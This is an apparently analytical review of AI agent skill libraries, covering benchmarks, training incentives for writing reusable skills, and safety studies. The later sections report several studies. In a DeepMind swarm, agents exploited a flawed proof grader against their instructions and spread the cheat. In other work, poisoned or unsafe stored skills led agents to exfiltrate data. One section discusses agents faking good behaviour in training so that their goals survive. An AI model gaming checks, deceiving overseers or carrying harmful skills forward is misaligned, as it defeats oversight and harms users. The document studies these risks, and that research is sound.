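4. It submits each one to a reviewer, another agent that hasn't seen the meta agent's reasoning. The reviewer rejects a version that changes nothing of substance, that the task agent never opens, or that doesn't work as written.
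5. It chooses the version to continue from, or stops. It may write at most four new versions per skill.

The meta agent's instructions are themselves a skill, the meta-skill, and the system can improve it in the same way. To score a meta-skill m, the system uses it to improve several starting skills and takes the average gain:

score(m) = average of [S(improved skill) − S(starting skill)]

S is the average reward over repeated attempts at the tasks. Tao and colleagues kept this scoring outside the part that the system can rewrite, so the system can't raise its score by changing the test.

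They evaluated the system on 83 SkillsBench tasks, with the Codex harness and GPT-6 Luna, an OpenAI model.

| Source of the skills | Pass rate (%) |
|---|---|
| No skills | 45.5 |
| Agent writes its own before the task | 42.9 |
| Anthropic's skill-creator | 48.0 |
| SkillEvolver, an earlier system that revises skills over two rounds | 54.5 |
| Skill∞ with its original meta-skill | 55.9 |
| People (curated skills) | 56.4 |
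| Skill∞ with the improved meta-skill | 60.7 |

Agents with self-generated skills again scored lower than agents without skills, but by 2.6 points instead of the 8 to 11 that Li and colleagues found. The systems that tested and revised their skills did much better. Most of the gain came from revision under the original meta-skill, and improving the meta-skill added another 4.8 points. Tao and colleagues attribute this to a stricter rule the system wrote for itself, under which a problem counts as fixed only when a new attempt makes progress on it, not when the revised skill merely mentions it.

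More rounds of testing helped further. On a subset of tasks, the pass rate was 12.5 per cent without a skill, 47.5 per cent when the meta agent could write one new version, and 82.5 per cent when it could write eight. Tao and colleagues picked these tasks because the system had already done well on them, so the increase would probably be smaller elsewhere.

Together with the other benchmarks, these results suggest that testing a skill matters more than when the agent writes it. In EvoClawBench, skills written after an attempt were barely better than skills written before one, and sometimes worse. The agent had learned something from its first attempt, but nobody checked whether the skill captured it. People's judgement was not always reliable either, since agents did worse on 13 of the 87 SkillsBench tasks when given curated skills that had passed a review.

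The comparison with people is not quite even, because Tao and colleagues tuned a separate skill for each of the 83 tasks, while Li and colleagues required curated skills to cover a class of problems and rejected any that gave away a particular solution. Curated skills still did better in cybersecurity (68.6 to 51.4 per cent), natural science (67.1 to 57.1) and finance (37.8 to 26.7). Automatic skills did better in software engineering (65.7 to 47.1 per cent) and mathematics (92.0 to 40.0), though mathematics had only five tasks. An agent can learn from repeated testing that its method fails, but testing may not supply specialist knowledge that the agent lacks.

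Improving one skill took an average of 8.7 million input tokens and 66,000 output tokens, so it is worthwhile only for jobs that recur often. For a one-time job with an automatic test, an agent might as well retry until it passes. The method also needs a reliable automatic test. The invoice script has one, since its entries must add up to the total on the last line, but a skill for writing tactful letters would not.

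### Opening the right skill

Even a well-tested skill has no effect if the agent doesn't open it. Li and colleagues found that agents usually opened curated skills, and most of the remaining failures came after they had done so. With self-generated skills, most of the Codex and Gemini CLI runs in their audit ignored the skills.

When Skill∞ tests a skill, the task agent has to decide from the description whether to open it, as it would in normal use. A vague description therefore shows up as a failure, and the meta agent can rewrite the description along with the instructions. Some other systems insert the skill into the prompt while they improve it, so they don't test whether an agent would choose it.

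In SkillFlow, agents that used stored skills more often didn't necessarily do better. GPT-5.3 Codex used a stored skill on 85 per cent of its tasks and lost six points. Kimi K2.5 used one on 67 per cent and solved one more task than before. Opus 4.6, which gained the most, used one on fewer than half. Qwen-Coder-Next wrote more than five skills per family but used a skill on only 12 per cent of its tasks.

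Observers noted the same habit outside benchmarks in the AI Village, a long-running public experiment in which several agents work together on open-ended goals. The agents wrote records that they did not return to.

### When the library grows

All these benchmarks keep libraries small. SkillsBench gives the agent a few skills chosen for each task. Zhao and colleagues empty the library after every family of tasks to keep search quality from affecting their results. In practice, an agent may have to find the right entry among hundreds of similar ones.

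Li and colleagues counted 2,014,000 public skills in the spring of 2026, up from about 37,000 in January. Skills listed by several sources are counted more than once, but even a small share of the total would be far more than any of these benchmarks offers an agent. Good results with a handful of relevant skills are weak evidence of how well an agent would do if it had to search through thousands.

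ContinualSkillBench is the longest test, with libraries that can grow over 100 tasks. GPT-4o built a larger library than GPT-5.3-Codex but used its skills less often. Guan and colleagues concluded that GPT-4o kept saving narrow skills for single tasks instead of merging related ones. Zhao and colleagues saw the same pattern in the Qwen models and some of the MiniMax results, where the number of skills rose after almost every task. The strongest libraries in SkillFlow had one or a few skills that the model kept revising. But a small library doesn't guarantee success. GPT-5.3 Codex wrote about as few skills as Opus 4.6 and lost ten tasks.

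The papers are also not fully independent sources of evidence, because several use tasks from SkillsBench. Tao and colleagues tested their system on them, and Zhao and colleagues drew 18 of their 64 starting tasks from the same benchmark. *SkillLearnBench* (2026), another benchmark for methods that write skills, adapted 17 of its 20 tasks from SkillsBench. Anything unusual about the SkillsBench tasks, such as the selection of tasks on which skills make a difference, therefore affects several results.

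Adding skills is easy to automate, but deciding which ones to keep is harder. The 30-day archiving rule in OpenClaw and Hermes doesn't catch a faulty skill that the agent uses every day, the kind that did the most damage in SkillFlow. To find such skills, the software would have to compare results with and without each one, as Li and colleagues did. This requires doing the same work at least twice and having some way to tell which result is better.

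## Why would an agent write a skill that pays off only after its episode ends?

Writing a skill takes work in one episode and helps in later ones. Suppose an agent needs ten extra steps to write and test a skill, which then saves four steps in each of five later episodes. The skill saves 20 steps in total, for a net gain of ten. But the episode in which the agent writes it is ten steps longer, however many later episodes use it. A myopic agent, whose choices depend only on outcomes within its own episode, should therefore not write the skill.

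An agent might write such a skill if it gives later episodes some weight. If each episode counts for γ times as much as the one before, the savings are worth 4(γ + γ² + γ³ + γ⁴ + γ⁵) steps at the moment of writing. With γ = 0.9, that is 14.7 steps, so the skill is worth writing. With γ = 0.6, it is 5.5 steps, so the skill isn't worth writing. The break-even value of γ is about 0.78.

Agents in products such as Hermes and OpenClaw often write skills, but this doesn't show that they consider later episodes. Writing a skill sometimes takes far fewer than ten extra steps. In January, the agent had to write the invoice script anyway to finish the import, so the only extra work was saving it with a description. If the agent's reward doesn't depend on the number of steps, a myopic agent has no reason to write a skill or to avoid writing one, so a habit or an instruction can determine whether it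 does.

### A planner that looks N steps ahead

Holtman (2021), in *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems*, provides a formal setting for the argument against writing such skills. He describes a hypothetical agent using two models, which he calls worlds. The agent acts in the learning world and records every change it observes there. A learning system turns this record into a function L that predicts the next state from a given state and action. At each time step, the agent builds a new planning world, a simulation that starts from the current state and uses L to project what would happen next. The agent finds the policy with the highest expected total reward in the planning world and takes the action that this policy recommends.

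An ordinary planner maximizes a discounted sum of rewards over an endless future. Holtman's short time horizon agent counts only rewards from the next N steps, although it keeps acting indefinitely. He concludes that this agent "will never put into motion any long term plans" in which it builds capabilities that pay off only after more than N steps. A skill library is such a capability when it pays off that late. Holtman considers the short horizon a possible safety feature, partly because overseers would have less to foresee when they interpret the agent's actions.

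Holtman's planning horizon moves forward with the agent, so it doesn't end when an episode does. Suppose a skill takes 10 steps to write and shortens a task from 20 steps to 16. Writing it and then doing three tasks takes 10 + 3 × 16 = 58 steps, compared with 60 without it. A planner that looks 60 steps ahead could find the skill worthwhile, even if the current episode is about to end. With a 30-step horizon, it would spend ten steps writing the skill and save only four.

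The conclusion holds only if the agent acts solely for reward in its planning world. Even Holtman's agent would write a skill if it received reward for the file within N steps, and an agent that sometimes acts at random to learn more could save one by accident. Language models are further from his design because no one sets an N inside them, and their choices come from training whose effect on their goals is hard to determine. When such an agent writes a skill, there are several possible explanations, and only one requires the agent itself to have a long goal horizon.

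### The skill is the assigned task

The simplest explanation is that someone asked for it. If a user runs Hermes's `/learn` command or tells an agent to use a skill-creator, writing the file is the agent's task for that episode, and the agent spends the ten steps on that task. The user is the one planning ahead, because they expect to need the skill next month.

A standing instruction has the same effect without a fresh request each time. In *Reinforcement Learning for Self-Improving Agent with Skill Library*, Wang, Yan and colleagues (2025) tested agents on AppWorld, a benchmark of everyday chores in simulated apps such as messaging, payments and music. They prompt the agent to define a new function when no stored one fits. The function must take parameters instead of fixed values, involve several steps and differ from the functions already in the library. The people who wrote the prompt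 chose these rules to make the library useful later, so the agent can follow them without considering future episodes itself.

Instructions alone worked badly. Qwen2.5-32B, an open model, completed 30.7 per cent of the standard test tasks with this prompt and a library, and 39.2 per cent with an ordinary prompt and no library. It stored more skills than the trained version of the same model but used fewer of them.

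### Copying people who document their work

Language models learn from text that people wrote, including commented code, installation guides and handover notes. People write handover notes with later work in mind, but a model that has learned to produce them can write one at the end of a job without any aim beyond that job, much as it might sign off an email politely.

Developers can strengthen an agent's habit of writing skills for later tasks. Wang and colleagues had a stronger model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet V2, work through groups of three similar AppWorld tasks, saving functions as it went. They kept a group only if Claude completed at least the first two tasks, because a failure on the second often indicated a bad skill from the first. They then trained Qwen on 1,129 of the resulting examples. The selection favoured skills that were useful later, but Qwen was only learning to imitate the examples.

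After this training, Qwen completed 55.2 per cent of the tasks, up from 30.7. When it used a stored skill, it succeeded more often than before. But it did not use skills on a larger share of tasks or have a larger library. Wang and colleagues concluded that imitation was not enough to teach the model to build and use a library well.

### An approver who expects later use

A third possibility is that someone rewards the agent immediately for writing the skill because they expect it to be useful later. *MONA* (Farquhar, Varma et al., 2025) introduces a training method based on this idea, called "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval". The method is designed to prevent multi-step reward hacking, in which an agent learns a series of actions that earns a high reward in a way its designers would not want.

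Ordinary reinforcement learning trains an agent to choose the action aᵢ in state sᵢ that maximises

r(sᵢ, aᵢ) + E[γr(sᵢ₊₁, aᵢ₊₁) + γ²r(sᵢ₊₂, aᵢ₊₂) + …]

The first term is the reward for the current action, and the rest is the expected reward for everything that follows. MONA drops the rest and adds an approval term:

rᴵ(sᵢ, aᵢ) + rᴬ(sᵢ, aᵢ)

Here rᴵ is the immediate reward and rᴬ is an overseer's estimate of how much the action improves future prospects. Farquhar and colleagues tested the method on steps within an episode, but the same arithmetic works if a whole episode counts as one step. If each step loses one point, the skill that takes ten steps to write loses ten. An overseer who expects five later uses, each saving four steps, gives 20 points. The writing episode then scores +10, so training favours writing the skill. If the overseer expects only two uses, the approval is 8 points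 and the total is −2, so training discourages it.

If the approver's score depended on whether later episodes used the skill, the agent would again be rewarded for future outcomes. Farquhar and colleagues therefore require that approval not depend on the action's observed consequences, though the approver may take as long as necessary to forecast them. They prove that, under this condition, an agent choosing action i has an incentive to control the current state and rewards but not later ones, whereas an ordinary agent has an incentive to control all of them.

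An agent trained on later rewards might learn to save a bad skill if it makes later tasks look successful. *MONA* includes an experiment with a similar structure, in which an agent wrote test cases for a programming problem and then wrote code to pass them. Under ordinary training, the agent learned to write trivially easy tests, so its measured reward was high but its code did badly on separate, better tests. The agent trained with MONA had a lower measured reward, but its code did much better on the separate tests.

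Under MONA, the approver is the one who considers long-term consequences. The agent still has an incentive to influence the approval, for example by making a skill look more useful than it is. It also won't learn to write a valuable skill if the approver can't see its value. Farquhar and colleagues don't recommend the method for present systems, where they consider the risks from long-range strategies limited. They also acknowledge that it removes only the incentive for such strategies that comes from reinforcement learning. A model might still pursue long-range plans because of a character instilled by other training.

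The approval can also teach the agent to look ahead. If the approver's scores accurately predict how useful a skill will be, an agent that wants high scores benefits from working out which tasks are likely to come up and what would help with them. It might use those forecasts only to predict the approver's opinion. Its behaviour would then look much like that of an agent that cares about the later tasks, at least until the approver made a mistake that the agent could recognise.

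### Training that pays for reuse

Developers can also train an agent across a series of tasks, crediting the episode that wrote a skill when a later episode uses it. According to *Progressive Agent Skill Generation via Reinforcement Learning* (2026), the main difficulty is that a skill's text doesn't reliably show whether the skill is good, so training has to run the skill and then work out how much of the result to credit to it.

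Wang and colleagues' method, SAGE, uses chains of two tasks. AppWorld groups its 750 tasks into 250 scenarios of three similar tasks each. In one scenario, the agent has to message any of the user's parents and siblings who don't have an account with the payment app Venmo, and then do the same for siblings and roommates. The agent starts the first task with an empty library. As it works, it defines functions and calls each one straight away. The system saves every function that runs without an error, and the agent can use the saved functions in the second task.

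In an example from Wang and colleagues, the trained agent took 14 turns on the first messaging task and wrote five functions, including one to log in to the phone app and one to check for Venmo accounts. The second task took five turns, one for each function. Because the agent does the first task by writing functions, it avoids much of the extra work in the opening example.

Let r₁ and r₂ be the ordinary rewards for the two tasks, each between 0 and 1. SAGE replaces them with

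R₁ = r₁ + 1 if both tasks succeed and the second used a skill from the first

R₂ = r₂ + 1 if the second task succeeds and used a skill from the first

Each task earns 2 points if both succeed with reuse, and 1 point if both succeed without it. If the first succeeds and the second fails, the first earns only 1, however good its functions were. The agent also loses a point if it ends a task without writing any code. The system runs each chain eight times and trains the model towards the runs that scored above the average for their position in the chain. The reward doesn't count steps, so the bonus is the same for a skill that saves one step as for one that saves ten.

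The table gives results on the 168 standard test tasks, averaged over three runs. A scenario counts as complete only if the agent succeeds on all three of its tasks.

| Training and testing | Tasks completed (%) | Scenarios completed (%) | Steps per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reinforcement learning, no library | 69.2 | 51.8 | 16.4 |
| SAGE | 72.0 | 60.7 | 12.1 |
| SAGE, tested with an empty library | 71.4 | 54.8 | 16.0 |
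| Chains of two, no bonus for reuse | 69.8 | 55.4 | 13.1 |
| Chains of two, bonus if both tasks succeed | 67.9 | 56.6 | 15.7 |
| SAGE with chains of three | 70.6 | 54.8 | 14.3 |

The agent completed about five more of the 56 scenarios than one given ordinary training. The library itself hardly affected how many single tasks the trained agent completed. Its main effect was to cut the average number of steps from 16.0 to 12.1.

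Without a bonus for reuse, the agent built a smaller library and used fewer of its skills, as one would expect when the first task's reward doesn't depend on the second. It still wrote some skills, presumably because the prompt and the imitation training had already taught it to. Skill use was even lower with a bonus given whenever both tasks succeeded, although that bonus did make the first task's reward depend on the second. Wang and colleagues suggest that many chains succeeded without any reuse early in training, so the bonus reinforced working without skills. Rewarding later success is therefore not enough to teach an agent to write skills if the reward is the same whether or not a skill contributed to that success.

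SAGE's default test made retrieval easier for its agents by giving each task only the skills from its own scenario. Replacing this with a simple search for similarly worded tasks gave almost the same results (72.0 and 60.1 per cent). A search that compared the task with the skills themselves lowered them to 66.3 and 56.0 per cent.

*SkillRL* (Xia, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar system in which the agent being trained never writes a skill. The agent, a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, is rewarded only for success on its current task, and OpenAI's o3 writes the library. The library starts with 55 skills drawn from recorded successes and failures, and the agent learns how to use them from o3's demonstrations. During training, the system checks the agent's success rate on each category of task. When a category falls below a threshold, o3 reads a sample of failed attempts and proposes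 new skills or changes to old ones. By the end, the library has 100 skills.

Xia and colleagues don't arrange the tasks in chains, because no reward has to pass from one task to another. The long-term goal is built into their training program, which has o3 write skills to improve later results, while o3 only carries out its assignment. The trained agent completed 89.9 per cent of tasks in ALFWorld, a text game about household chores, compared with 77.6 per cent for ordinary reinforcement learning. With the library frozen at its first 55 skills, it completed 84.4 per cent, so the skills that o3 added during training account for less than half of the gain.

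*ARISE* (2026) criticises earlier methods for updating the library separately from the reinforcement learning objective, and has one model both manage the skills and do the tasks. Two other systems reward skill writing according to later results, but separate it from the work on the task. In *SkillOS*, Ouyang, Yan and colleagues (2026) train a curator model to add, edit and delete skills while a second model, which they leave unchanged, does the tasks. They use another model to label tasks by topic and common pitfalls, and group related ones. The curator's main reward is the average success rate on all tasks in a group except the first, which starts with an empty library.

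Ouyang and colleagues add smaller rewards for valid commands, for keeping the library short and for skills that a judging model considers likely to be useful. The last reward is a form of approval, but the total reward also depends on observed results, so SkillOS does not meet MONA's condition. On ALFWorld, the agent succeeded on 47.9 per cent of tasks without a library, 53.1 per cent with an untrained 8-billion-parameter curator and 61.2 per cent with the same curator after training. With Google's much larger Gemini 2.5 Pro as curator, without this training, the agent succeeded on only 50.7 per cent.

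Lu, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *SkillRise*, use a single model for both roles. It works through three related tasks, ordered from simple to complex. In a simulated online shop, for example, the order depends on how many features the requested product must have. After each task except the last, the model rewrites a single skill document, which is the only thing it carries into the next task. If the rewards for the three tasks are r₁, r₂ and r₃, the model earns rᵢ for solving task i. For rewriting the document, it earns

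after task 1: 0.6r₂ + 0.36r₃

after task 2: 0.6r₃

The same weights therefore learn both to solve tasks as a myopic agent would and to write skills for use up to two tasks later. Writing never competes with the current task, because it happens after the task ends and has its own reward.

SkillRise completed 85.9 per cent of its ALFWorld test tasks on the first attempt, 2.3 points more than the next-best method, and led by 7.1 points in the online shop and 8.5 in a set of science experiments. Lu and colleagues attribute these gains to routines that the model absorbed into its weights, so the gains aren't evidence that the document helped. Their test of longer series is more relevant. On ALFWorld, success rose from 83.6 per cent in series of two tasks to 87.5 per cent in series of six, although training had used only series of three. But the difference is five of the 128 test tasks, and the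 first-attempt score lies between the two.

These methods reward results only a short way ahead, one task for SAGE and two for SkillRise. If SkillRise's rewards were steps saved, its training would value the skill from the opening example at 4 × 0.96 = 3.8 steps, well below the ten steps needed to write it. SkillRise can still teach a model to write such skills because its rewards don't subtract the steps spent on writing.

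Maintaining a library raises the same problem. Song, Pu and Zhao (2026) point out in *SkillOps* that an agent can repair a failure during a task but leave the fault in the library, where it can cause another failure. A myopic agent that finds a wrong date format in the invoice skill has a reason to work around it but not to correct the file. SkillOps therefore runs maintenance outside the tasks, using a rule-based program that merges duplicates, repairs or retires failing skills and adds missing checks. Adding it to agents that search for skills raised their success rates by 0.7 to 2.9 percentage points.

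### An agent that cares about later episodes

The remaining explanation is that the agent writes the skill because its own goals extend to results in later episodes. Developers might not intend this, but training could produce it in several ways.

An agent might write a skill that is useful only after its episode ends because it is imitating someone who plans ahead. A model that takes on the role of a far-sighted manager might copy the manager's long-range aims along with the writing style. Training might also produce long-range goals if it favours goals that take less to specify. "Keep the accounts correct" is simpler than "keep the accounts correct until this episode ends", so training might then favour the goal without a deadline, even though both earn the same reward.

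Selection in an outer loop could also lead an agent to write such skills. A developer might run 100 copies of an agent for 50 days, training each on its daily results, and then replace the 50 worst copies with duplicates of the 50 best. The daily training doesn't reward a copy for helping the next day's episode, but the selection does, because copies whose early episodes leave useful files will have better totals over the 50 days. Engineers apply similar, though probably much weaker, selection when they choose between training set-ups by comparing results over several weeks. A skill library makes this kind of selection more effective because it gives each episode a way to affect the next.

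An agent could also cooperate with agents in other episodes without caring about them directly. It might reason that the earlier ones ran on the same model and faced the same choice, so if it decides to write skills, they probably did too, and it benefits from theirs. This reasoning is unusual, and training on the results of single episodes would discourage it whenever writing a skill worsens the result of the current episode.

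The most worrying route to this behavior starts with an agent whose goals differ from the ones its developers intended. If it cares only about the current episode, it pursues its own goal openly, gets a low reward, and training changes it. An agent that also cares about later episodes has a reason to behave well during training so that its goals survive. Behaving well earns more reward immediately, so training might strengthen the agent's concern for later episodes even though its reward doesn't depend on what happens in them. Such an agent might write excellent skills for as long as training rewarded it for doing so.

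Training across tasks rewards agents for helping later episodes, but people disagree about whether it would make agents care about those episodes. One view is that training reinforces whatever behaviour earned rewards in the past. SAGE may just have taught Qwen to write general functions with parameters, which Qwen could do without considering who will call them. The opposing view is that an agent that plans by predicting consequences can adapt before any new reward arrives, so selection should favour planners in a changing environment. Others reply that planning works only if the agent's predictions are good, and that training may find simpler habits more easily. The reported scores of SAGE and SkillRise fit both views.

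### Telling the explanations apart

A saved skill looks much the same whatever led the agent to write it. An experimenter could look for the reason by changing the situation and seeing whether the agent still writes skills. The table lists the behaviour expected under each explanation.

| Why the agent writes | Nobody mentions skills | The agent learns that the folder will be deleted after the episode | The user says not to save anything |
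|---|---|---|---|
| Assigned task | It stops | It writes if the instruction still stands | It stops |
| Copied habit | It continues, in familiar formats | It often continues | It mostly stops |
| Training on approval | It continues where an approver would expect reuse | It stops if the approver would have taken this into account | It stops if approvers disliked disobedience |
| Training on reuse | It continues, mainly on tasks like those in training | It may continue, since the library always survived in training | Uncertain, unless training included such requests |
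| Concern for later episodes | It continues if later episodes would benefit | It stops, or saves the skill somewhere else | It may look for a way to save it anyway |

Varying the expected number of reuses would also help. An agent that writes skills out of habit should write about as many for a one-time job as for a weekly one, while an agent that weighs the benefits should write more for the weekly job and give up more in the current episode to do so. But this test can't distinguish an agent that cares about later episodes from one that cares about a user who does. Those two agents would behave differently only when the user's wishes conflict with the later benefit, as in the last column.

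Of these experiments, the ablations by Wang and colleagues come closest to such a test, but they changed the agent's training, not what it knew about the future. The finished agent also had a prompt that required functions, was trained to imitate Claude's examples and was rewarded for reuse, so any of the first four explanations in the table except approval could account for its skills.

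## What besides competence can a library pass to later episodes?

A stored skill passes on the assumptions under which it once worked, any omission of precautions, and any trick that got past the check. Some of these faults, such as the wrong unit in the skill about a 3D scan, only lower an agent's score. Others let the agent complete its task but cause harm in the process.

In *Your Agent May Misevolve*, Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025) use "misevolution" for cases in which an agent changes itself in unintended ways that lead to undesirable or harmful outcomes. They studied agents that retrain their own weights, collect memories, write tools or rearrange their workflows. Their experiment on tools comes closest to a skill library.

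### A tool in its second job

The experiment has 25 cases, each built around a different type of security weakness. In each case, the agent does two similar tasks in a row. The first is an ordinary request, such as extracting an archive to a given folder, and the agent may write and store a tool for it. In this example, the second task is to extract another archive, which may contain a file whose path points outside the folder, so careless extraction could overwrite a system file. Gemini 2.5 Pro then judges whether the agent handled the second task unsafely.

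Across eight models, the unsafe rate averaged 65.5 per cent, ranging from 56 per cent for Gemini 2.5 Pro, which was also the judge, to 76 per cent for GPT-4o. The paper's introduction gives a figure of "over 76%", but only GPT-4o reached 76. With 25 cases, the best and worst models differ by five cases.

The unsafe cases had two causes. In 34.5 per cent of all cases, the stored tool itself was vulnerable. In another 31 per cent, the tool was secure, but the agent used it unsafely, typically by leaving out a security check that the second task needed.

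Shao and colleagues illustrate the problem with an agent that wrote a tool for finding personal information in customer data. The tool looked for a fixed list of items, such as names and phone numbers. When the agent later used the same tool on medical records, the tool missed ages and postal codes, which can help to identify a patient. In the four-part definition by Jiang and colleagues, the fault lies in the applicability condition, which should have limited the tool to customer data. Searching for tools by comparing descriptions would probably make the mistake more likely, because "finds personal information" fits both tasks equally well.

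These rates don't show how much of the harm comes from storing tools. A model that writes a vulnerable extraction function for the first task might write the same function for the second even if it started from scratch.

Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice*, repeated the experiment with 11 newer models. The agent searched its tool library, received the three tools with the most similar descriptions, and decided whether to use one. Harm rates ranged from 24 per cent for GPT-5.2 to 56 per cent for Gemini 3 Pro and averaged 43 per cent. The replication isn't independent, because some researchers worked on both studies.

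Liu and colleagues report that the rate was zero for every model before the agents could build up tools. But they count a case as harmful only if the agent reuses a stored tool and the result is unsafe, so an agent with no stored tools scores zero even if it writes dangerous code itself. This comparison therefore doesn't show how much harm comes from reuse either.

They also tried a simple safeguard, an instruction reminding the agent to treat its own tools and downloaded code as potentially unsafe. Of the ten models with published results, seven did better, two stayed the same and one did worse. Gemini 3 Pro improved most, from 56 to 16 per cent. Four of the other improvements were only one or two cases out of 25.

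The reminder worked better against hostile code from outside. Liu and colleagues also gave agents public software projects containing hidden malicious code, and the agents adopted the projects in 82 to 95 per cent of 371 cases. The reminder cut Claude Sonnet 4.5's adoption rate from 86 to 3 per cent, but the model's harm rate for reusing its own tools stayed at 40 per cent. A warning may help a model recognise an attack without helping it notice that its own tool doesn't suit a new job.

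### Two checks that Shao and colleagues proposed

Shao and colleagues propose two kinds of checks for tools. Before a tool enters the library, software would scan its code for known weaknesses without running it. Each time an agent wanted to reuse the tool, a language model would judge whether it was safe in the new context. They did not test either check.

Their results suggest why both would be needed. A scan could catch vulnerable tools, which caused about half of the unsafe cases. It would find nothing wrong with the tool for personal information, because that code has no security flaw. Only a judgement at the time of reuse can take the medical records into account. However, that judgement adds a model call to every reuse, which reduces the savings that make a stored tool worthwhile.

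*SkillHarness* (2026), which describes a system for agents that operate computers, moves part of this judgement to an earlier stage. Each stored skill carries a "boundary", a set of learned conditions for when an agent may safely use it, and the system can require the environment to meet those conditions before the skill runs. Boundaries presumably work best against dangers that came up while the agent was learning the skill.

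### Harm that survives a reset

Mao, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Practice Makes Unsafe*, tested whether harm carries over between episodes when only the library is kept. They combined four agents (Claude Code, Codex, Hermes and OpenClaw) with five published methods for turning experience into skills, and also tested Hermes's built-in method, for 21 combinations. All used the model MiniMax-M2.7. Each task was a separate episode that began with a blank conversation on a fresh copy of the system.

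Mao and colleagues arranged the tasks in 25 series of 21. Within a series, groups of three malicious tasks alternated with groups of three related harmless ones, and the method updated the library after each group. Each series ended with three harmless tasks, for which the agent could search only the stored skill files.

In one example, a user asks Claude Code to write a script that runs automatically in a code project and sends local settings files to a team address, and to save this as the standard convention. Many tasks later, someone requests only the standard scripts for a fresh copy of the project. The agent follows the saved skill, and the new script sends private settings to an outside address. Without the skill, the agent handles the same request safely.

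A library can pass on unsafe behaviour only if the agent writes an unsafe procedure into a skill, retrieves that skill in a later episode, and follows it. All 21 combinations of method and agent wrote unsafe skills, 19 retrieved them in the final tasks, and 15 then did harm. The worst method, EvoSkill, led to harm in 25 to 31 per cent of the final tasks, depending on the agent. SkillOpt wrote very broad unsafe skills on OpenClaw, but because of poor search the agent never retrieved them and so did no harm in the final tasks.

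Most of this harm came from the malicious tasks. When Mao and colleagues replaced them with harmless ones, the average harm rate in the final tasks fell from 13.1 to 1.5 per cent. In two of the combinations, just three malicious tasks raised the average harm rate from 16.0 to 35.3 per cent, and nine raised it to 41.3 per cent. The 16.0 per cent is hard to reconcile with the 1.5 per cent in the other experiment, which also had no malicious tasks, so the increase is better evidence than the exact levels.

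The first three malicious tasks also raised the share of final tasks that the agent completed, from 30.0 to 55.3 per cent. An unsafe skill can therefore be useful, so someone who judges a library only by how many tasks the agent completes could miss the unsafe skills in it.

Mao and colleagues then built a safeguard called SafeEvolve. When a method proposes a skill, one model scores its risk and marks unsafe passages, and another may delete or narrow those passages but not add text. When the agent searches the library, the system ranks skills by usefulness and risk. If a task ends in harm, the system counts it against every skill the agent retrieved for that task, and it retires skills whose count gets too high. A variant, SafeEvolve-UP, accepts a repair only if the skill still works on a small set of harmless tasks.

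The table gives results for the final tasks on OpenClaw, averaged over two methods for writing skills. SecureClaw is an existing security add-on that applies fixed rules.

| Safeguard | Retrieved an unsafe skill (%) | Did harm (%) | Completed the task (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 35.3 | 21.3 | 53.3 |
| SafeEvolve's controls, guided only by usefulness | 30.7 | 8.0 | 72.0 |
| SecureClaw | 24.7 | 4.7 | 60.0 |
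| SafeEvolve | 8.7 | 4.0 | 40.7 |
| SafeEvolve-UP | 11.3 | 5.3 | 52.0 |

SafeEvolve cut the rate of harm from 21.3 to 4.0 per cent, but the agent's task completion rate also fell by 12.7 percentage points. SafeEvolve-UP avoided most of that drop. SecureClaw did slightly better than SafeEvolve-UP on both harm and completed tasks, although the agent still retrieved unsafe skills more often. Out of 150 final tasks each, SafeEvolve did harm in six, SecureClaw in seven and SafeEvolve-UP in eight, so these differences could be due to chance. The version guided only by usefulness cut harm by more than half and completed the most tasks, so ordinary quality control may prevent much of the harm that a safety check would.

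These results support checking skills both when an agent writes them and when it reuses them. They don't test the fresh judgement Shao and colleagues proposed, since SafeEvolve relies on a skill's risk score and its record. The tool for personal information could have a clean record from customer data, so SafeEvolve might let the agent use it on medical records.

### How a false proof spread through a shared library

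A library that several agents share can spread a bad method much faster. Jack Clark's *Import AI 472* summarises a case from Google DeepMind's 2026 paper *A Case Study on Emergent Cheating and Whistleblowing in Autonomous Research Swarms*. The researchers gave 100 agents running on Gemini 3.1 Pro a set of 71 mathematical problems, ranging from simple exercises to unsolved conjectures, and required proofs that software could check. The agents could post on a public board, message each other and read a shared library, to which the system added every proof the automatic grader accepted. Their instructions forbade cheating and warned that the system would detect it.

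After about an hour, the agents had correctly solved 37 problems. Then one agent found a weakness in the grader, which accepted a submission that did not prove the original statement. Over the next 27 minutes, the shortcut spread through the library and later through messages, and the agents "solved" the remaining 34 problems.

The DeepMind researchers sorted the agents into four groups:

- 9 per cent ignored the rule and used the shortcut.
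- 5 per cent hesitated at first but then used it too.
- 24 per cent refused and objected. They warned other agents, filed bug reports or stopped work in protest.
- 62 per cent never noticed, because the problems ran out too quickly.

The agents that changed their minds had seen false proofs enter the library without penalty, and some concluded that the warning in their instructions was a bluff. The rules also put honest agents at a disadvantage. A problem left the pool once it counted as solved, so a false proof could make an agent's honest work on it worthless. Agents that objected couldn't remove a false proof or formally dispute it, and nobody was reading their complaints during the run.

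The shortcut spread between agents in one run, not from one episode to the next. This still matters for skill libraries because the library admitted proofs that passed a check, which is how many skill libraries admit skills. Voyager's verifier would likewise have saved a program that only appeared to kill a zombie. If the check has a flaw, the library can collect methods that exploit it, and other agents may mistake them for good examples.

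According to The Next Web's *100 DeepMind agents were told not to cheat. 14% did anyway*, the agent that found a way to cheat saved it in its own memory as a breakthrough to keep for future runs. If the harness kept that note, later episodes could inherit the method. The Next Web also reports that the behaviour recurred in independent runs, which suggests that the set-up encouraged cheating even without an inherited note. One agent discovered the cheating by auditing the proofs stored in the library, and it then alerted others.

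### The argument that memory changes alignment

Saved skills and shortcuts give an agent ways to do a task. Some writers argue that stored experience could also change what an agent is trying to achieve. This would affect its alignment, which is how well its aims and behaviour match what its developers or users intend. Developers usually shape alignment by training the weights, but on this view it could change even while the weights stay fixed.

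Herd (2025) argues in *LLM AGI will have memory, and memory changes alignment* that what an agent learns affects how it applies the goals it already has. He expects agents to gain lasting memory because an agent that can learn on the job is worth more, much as a worker who couldn't form new memories would be hard to employ. He gives the example of a child who becomes a vegetarian after learning that meat comes from killing animals. Similarly, an agent trained to be helpful, harmless and honest towards people might conclude that "people" includes some animals or AI systems, and store that conclusion. It would then apply its stated values very differently, even though neither those values nor its weights had changed.

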